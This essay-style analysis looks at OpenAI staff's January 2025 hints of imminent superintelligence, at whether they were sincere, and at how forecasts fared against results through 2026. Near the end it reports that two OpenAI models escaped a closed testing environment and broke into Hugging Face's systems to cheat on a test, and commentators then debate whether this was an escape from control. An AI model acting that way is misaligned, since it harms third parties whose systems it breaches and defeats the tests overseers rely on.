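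Mowshowitz had a simpler explanation of the FrontierMath secrecy. He supposed that OpenAI made confidential deals with all its data suppliers and that nobody there had seen a problem with this one. In his view, OpenAI acted this way "because that is who they are", not because of a specific plan. The vague posts could also have been unplanned. The New York magazine article described cryptic posts by OpenAI employees in 2024 and other employees telling people to calm down. Altman repeated this cycle when he wrote in January that the hype was out of control "again", and a company can fall into such a cycle without anyone designing it.

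Ruthenis leaned slightly towards the explanation that the hype was a deliberate campaign, but objected that OpenAI would not need such childish tactics if it really had agents that could replace large numbers of workers. This objection counts more against a secret breakthrough than against a campaign, since a company with less to show has more reason to hint. Neither Ruthenis nor the other critics produced an instruction, a leaked message or a former employee's testimony pointing to coordination.

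If OpenAI had a plan for these posts, it was not a very good one. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, found it odd that a company building something it considered pivotal and possibly dangerous reported its progress mainly through "vague and oracular X posts." Janus, a pseudonymous researcher of language models, ignored the posts. Janus thought they only reflected hype "back at the masses" and conveyed nothing of what it was like to meet something unprecedented. Janus wrote that they made it seem as if nothing was happening, though something still might be. Ruthenis had counted Janus among those who thought for a while that something might be happening. Mollick's criticism holds whatever the motive was. If OpenAI's staff believed that superintelligence was near, the public needed a plain account of their reasons.

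### Evidence that they believed it

The posts themselves do little to settle the question, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that OpenAI's staff are sincere. Suppose also that sincere staff would post in this way with probability 0.6, and insincere staff with probability 0.7. After seeing the posts, the reader should put the chance of sincerity at

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46,

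or 46%, down from 50%. Ten such posts would bring it down to about 18% if each were independent evidence, but colleagues copy one another's style, so ten posts are worth little more than one.

Better evidence would be an action that sincere people take much more often than insincere ones. If one in ten sincere employees would take a step that required personal sacrifice, but only one in a hundred insincere employees would, seeing an employee take it would raise the probability that they are sincere from 50% to about 91%.

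Similar statements from competitors fall well short of that standard. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CNBC that week that he was more confident than ever that "we are very close to powerful capabilities", and predicted that AI would be better than humans at almost everything within two or three years. The journalist Kevin Roose remarked that such forecasts were not unusual among AI insiders, which makes it easier to believe that Altman meant what he said. But Amodei was also raising money, and critics doubted his sincerity too. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked why Amodei kept working on AI if he thought its risks were about as large as its benefits, and called him "a little two-faced".

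Altman has at least been consistent. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he had believed since before OpenAI existed that building AGI, and making it a force for good, would be among the most exciting things anyone could do. That belief is about AGI's value rather than how close it is. In July 2026, when he was openly saying that the singularity had arrived, he told an interviewer that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about "what is the next thing", according to Fortune (2026). Years of consistency fit with sincere belief, but also with a sales pitch that keeps working.

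The resignation of Steven Adler, a safety researcher, comes closer to a costly signal. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler announced on 27 January that he had left OpenAI after four years. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and when he thought about how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. Leaving a leading AI company usually means giving up much money and influence, and people who privately thought AGI was a marketing story would have little reason to leave out of fear of it.

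But Adler had left late in 2024, before the January posts, and he did not claim to have seen a secret system. He complained that companies were racing towards AGI when none of them knew how to make it safe. Employees who leave as he did also tend to be the most worried, and may not be typical of those who stay. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His case suggests that a belief in dangerous AI and a strong commercial drive coexisted at OpenAI.

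Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in a blog post covered by TechSpot that he thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. He also wrote that OpenAI paid close attention to X, that someone there would probably read any viral post about the company, and that a friend joked it "runs on twitter vibes". His account makes a cynical campaign less likely, but it weakens the excuse that staff were only joking among themselves, because people who followed X that closely must have had a fair idea of how others would take their jokes.

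## How the January claims compare with what followed

The deadlines for several predictions made in January 2025 have since passed, though outsiders may never know what OpenAI's staff believed at the time. The rumour had the shortest deadline. Axios reported that a breakthrough would come within weeks, and the anonymous accounts said superintelligence was "weeks, not years" away.

### What OpenAI released within weeks

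On 23 January, OpenAI released Operator, the first of three products it released in the two weeks after Altman's denial. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages through screenshots and types, clicks and scrolls as a person would. OpenAI suggested using it to fill out forms, order groceries and create memes. Operator asked for approval before placing an order, gave control back to the user when it got stuck, and had trouble making slideshows and managing calendars. Only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use it. Willison, in *Introducing Operator*, wrote that the plan cost $200 a month and that the product looked very similar to a demonstration Anthropic had released in October.

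OpenAI released the small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, after previewing it in December. Mowshowitz reported that Altman had said in advance that it was worse than o1-pro, the company's best available model, at most things but much faster. Even so, it was a strong model for its price. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* ranks it second of the 91 models Epoch tracked at the time. The release also let people who did not pay for ChatGPT try a reasoning model for the first time. OpenAI (2025) gave a provisional FrontierMath score of over 32% when o3-mini could run its own code. That was higher than the score of about 25% that had caused a stir in December, and o3-mini was a much cheaper model.

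Deep research, released on 2 February, came closest to the "Ph.D.-level super-agents" in the Axios article. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web to answer a user's question, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) compares the results to a research analyst's work and calls the product "a significant step toward our broader goal of developing AGI." The agent ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, and scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The older o1 had scored 9.1%, but deep research could search the web and run code during the test, so the gap overstates how much the underlying model had improved. OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes made up facts, conveyed its uncertainty poorly and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours.

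Axios got the timing right, since deep research came out exactly two weeks after its article. The employees who were "jazzed and spooked" may have been trying it out. But none of the three products could do anything like the payment software project that Axios had described. The anonymous accounts were much less accurate. No superintelligence appeared within weeks, and by April OpenAI was running the cheaper version of deep research on o4-mini, a small model from the generation that the accounts had said OpenAI would hide until 2026. Altman was fair in describing what was coming as "very cool stuff" and in warning people to expect much less than AGI.

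### Whether agents joined the workforce

Altman forecast that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. But Mollick, who had spent a lot of time with the agents available that January, found them "too fragile" for complicated tasks.

A year later, Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the prediction had failed. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said ChatGPT would do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms in 2025. Newport described ChatGPT Agent, the successor to Operator, spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools." Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had overpredicted and that this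 would be the decade of the agent rather than the year.

Newport made an exception for computer programming, where he thought agents were already impressive. He dated that success to before 2025, but Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent in May. Both should count in Altman's favour, because they are the best examples of agents that started doing paid work in the year he named. The gap between coding and other tasks also fits Gwern's doubt in January that being very good at coding would make a model good at booking plane tickets.

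Figures on use point to steady adoption and a small overall effect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI forecasting, reported that workers had help from AI on 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. That figure includes help of any kind, so it provides little information about agents working on their own. Todd also found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. However, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines. Companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so these announcements are weak evidence of what agents can do.

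Altman was right about the "first" agents if programming agents count, but there is little sign that agents materially changed the output of companies in general during 2025. He wrote only that this "may" happen, so the forecast was not strictly wrong, but it created an expectation that most of the year's products did not meet.

Altman later sounded much less dramatic about AI's effect on jobs. Claims Journal reported his view in May 2026 in *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, and Newport quoted him as "delighted" to have been wrong on the subject. These remarks did not retract his January forecast, which was about output, because a company can use far more AI without cutting jobs.

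### The disappointment over GPT-5

In January 2025 Marcus said the o3 presentation distracted from OpenAI's struggle to build "a viable system worthy of the name GPT-5." When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, many users found it a smaller advance than they had been led to expect. Critics took this as confirmation that OpenAI had exaggerated and that progress in language models was slowing.

The disappointment with GPT-5 is good evidence on the first point. People had expected more partly because OpenAI's staff had encouraged them to, and the hints of superintelligence in January made a better chatbot in August less impressive. The disappointment is poor evidence that progress was slowing, because people were comparing GPT-5 with their hopes, and a model can fall short of those even when progress continues at the usual rate.

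Even Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists and prominent sceptics of rapid takeoff, warned against reading too much into GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 that they might not have understood that view. They expect AI to change society slowly because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology, so one model, weak or strong, is little evidence for or against their position. Their argument fits the employment figures for 2025 and 2026 fairly well.

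### Forecasts and results

FrontierMath allows a more precise comparison because forecasters had given probabilities for OpenAI's score. In January 2025 the forecasting group Sentinel reported a 50% chance that OpenAI would score at least 50% by the end of the year, a one-in-six chance that it would reach 75%, and a 4% chance that it would reach 90%. These probabilities seemed too low to Mowshowitz, though not crazy. He pointed out that FrontierMath is effectively several tests of different difficulty, so a model could master the easiest problems and still score below 50%.

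The best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, according to Todd. OpenAI missed even the lowest of the three marks, and forecasters who had just seen the o3 announcement were, if anything, slightly too optimistic about that year. A 50% forecast isn't a bad one just because the event didn't happen, though. Scores then rose very quickly, reaching 94% by September 2026, less than nine months after the deadline by which forecasters had thought such a result very unlikely.

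Forecasts about 2026, and several about other measures, turned out to be much too low. Todd compared his own forecasts, most of which he made in August 2025, and those of several other groups with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
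| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

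Todd predicted higher scores on the two tests than most people did, but his forecasts were still far too low. He blamed this partly on misunderstanding how scores grow. On a steady trend, he wrote, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Epoch AI had measured the released o3 at about 10% in April 2025, so a score of 40% in December meant two doublings in a little over eight months. At that pace, the score would reach 80% by about May 2026. This calculation is rough, because Epoch AI had changed the set of problems and scores can't exceed 100%, but it shows how adding a few points each quarter could produce a forecast that was far too low.

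AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Marcus had good reasons in January 2025 to doubt that language models could reason reliably, but he underestimated how far they could get in mathematics despite their errors.

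Across all these forecasts, Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little." Todd suggested that a reader who expected leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

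This is the best evidence that Altman's general optimism was more accurate than his critics allowed, but Todd's rule is generous. Something promised in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, which Todd does not say, the change Altman had suggested for 2025 could arrive as late as the end of 2027, and AGI "during this president's term" could slip from January 2029 to 2037. A business that hired or fired people based on the original dates could lose a lot of money. The rule also works much better for what AI can do than for its effect on the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected little change by this point.

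The deadlines for Altman's more ambitious claims have not passed. Trump's term, within which he expected AGI, has two years left, and his "few thousand days" to superintelligence will not run out until the 2030s. His claim to know how to build AGI looks more plausible than it did, because the methods he was relying on kept working. Todd names four sources of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and better software for turning models into agents. All four were still producing gains in October 2026. Gwern's worry that the method behind o1 might be a trick that worked only once has not come true.

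### From "near the singularity" to "in the singularity"

Altman's six-word story had left it "unclear" which side of the singularity we were on. Five months later he answered that question in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, and in theory a traveller could cross it without noticing anything unusual. Altman argued that the least likely part of the work was already done, because the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 would take AI very far. He also admitted that the world seemed "much less weird" than one would expect, since robots were not walking the streets and people still died of disease.

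Fortune interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and suggested that new research on AI that modifies its own code might prove Altman right. McKay's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* summarised the essay as describing a singularity that arrives "almost imperceptibly." In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz was glad that Altman had published his thoughts but objected to their comforting tone. He thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine." He was accusing Altman of playing down the danger, which is almost the opposite of the usual accusation of hype.

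In December 2025 Altman marked OpenAI's tenth anniversary with an essay, *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025), that did not use the word "singularity." He wrote that the company was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within ten more years, but that in some sense daily life would change very little. This timeline is compatible with his statement in June that humanity was "close" to superintelligence, since someone who thinks an event will probably happen within five years can be nearly certain that it will happen within ten.

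Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that we were "now, like, in the singularity." He said OpenAI was living through what its staff used to discuss over lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News. Days earlier, the company had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Elon Musk also wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to an X post that mentioned the incident.

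Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted his view in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that escaping human control is only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models had been trying to finish a task people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

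Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney used an older definition. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. Riemer and Peter argued that neither condition holds. A language model's internal settings do not change while people use it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. People have to start another training run to make a better model. Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea of a single scale on which a machine could overtake people, since AI is far better than humans at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

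A takeoff does not require a model to rewrite itself while it is running, which weakens Riemer and Peter's point about training. AI systems could speed up progress by helping to build their successors, and Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. The important question is how much of that work still depends on people, and they have a good case that humans were still running the process. Their objection to a single scale is a problem for both sides. If machines cannot meaningfully surpass people in general, the claim that machines have not done so is as hard to assess as Altman's claim that the moment has arrived.

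The meaning of "singularity" had changed considerably by then. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's version with futurist Ray Kurzweil's, who popularised the term in a 2005 book. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045, with an unmistakable break when machines overtook people. Altman describes a change that begins while people are still in charge and life feels normal.

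Altman's claim is easy to test if the singularity means a sudden break, after which progress is impossible to predict or control. Ordinary life in July 2026 would then be strong evidence against him. If the change is gradual, ordinary life tells us very little, because he said in advance that life would feel ordinary, and almost any new ability can be taken as further evidence that the change is under way. Altman may well be right that a real takeoff would look like this from the inside, and his explanation of the six-word story had already allowed for a critical moment that nobody could recognise. But he has not said what would show that he was wrong. A long stall after June 2025 would have embarrassed him, but there wasn't one. To make the claim properly testable, he would need to name something measurable, such as how much of OpenAI's research runs without human help or how much faster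 each new model arrives because of it.

### What hindsight can show

Later results show whether the optimism of OpenAI's staff was accurate, but they provide very little evidence of whether it was sincere or whether the staff had good enough reasons for it at the time. Suppose that three employees posted the same optimistic remark in January 2025. One had watched a new model keep improving in training, another was repeating what colleagues said at lunch, and the third didn't believe the remark at all. The progress since then would make all three right.

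The public evidence that January was mixed. Todd recalls that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older trend, and many of his forecasts fell between the two. Anyone who was confident then was either relying on private results or going beyond the evidence. Noam Brown had told Gwern that OpenAI had unpublished breakthroughs, so private results are a real possibility, but only the company's internal records from that winter could show how strong they were. Altman's forecast that agents might join the workforce disappointed people, since agents struggled with drop-down menus in 2025, but that does not mean he was lying.

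Altman's later statements do not settle whether he was sincere either. In July 2026, ABC News quoted him as saying of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." The remark sounds heartfelt, but he risked little by making it, and after eighteen months of rapid progress it took much less conviction than a similar remark would have in January 2025.
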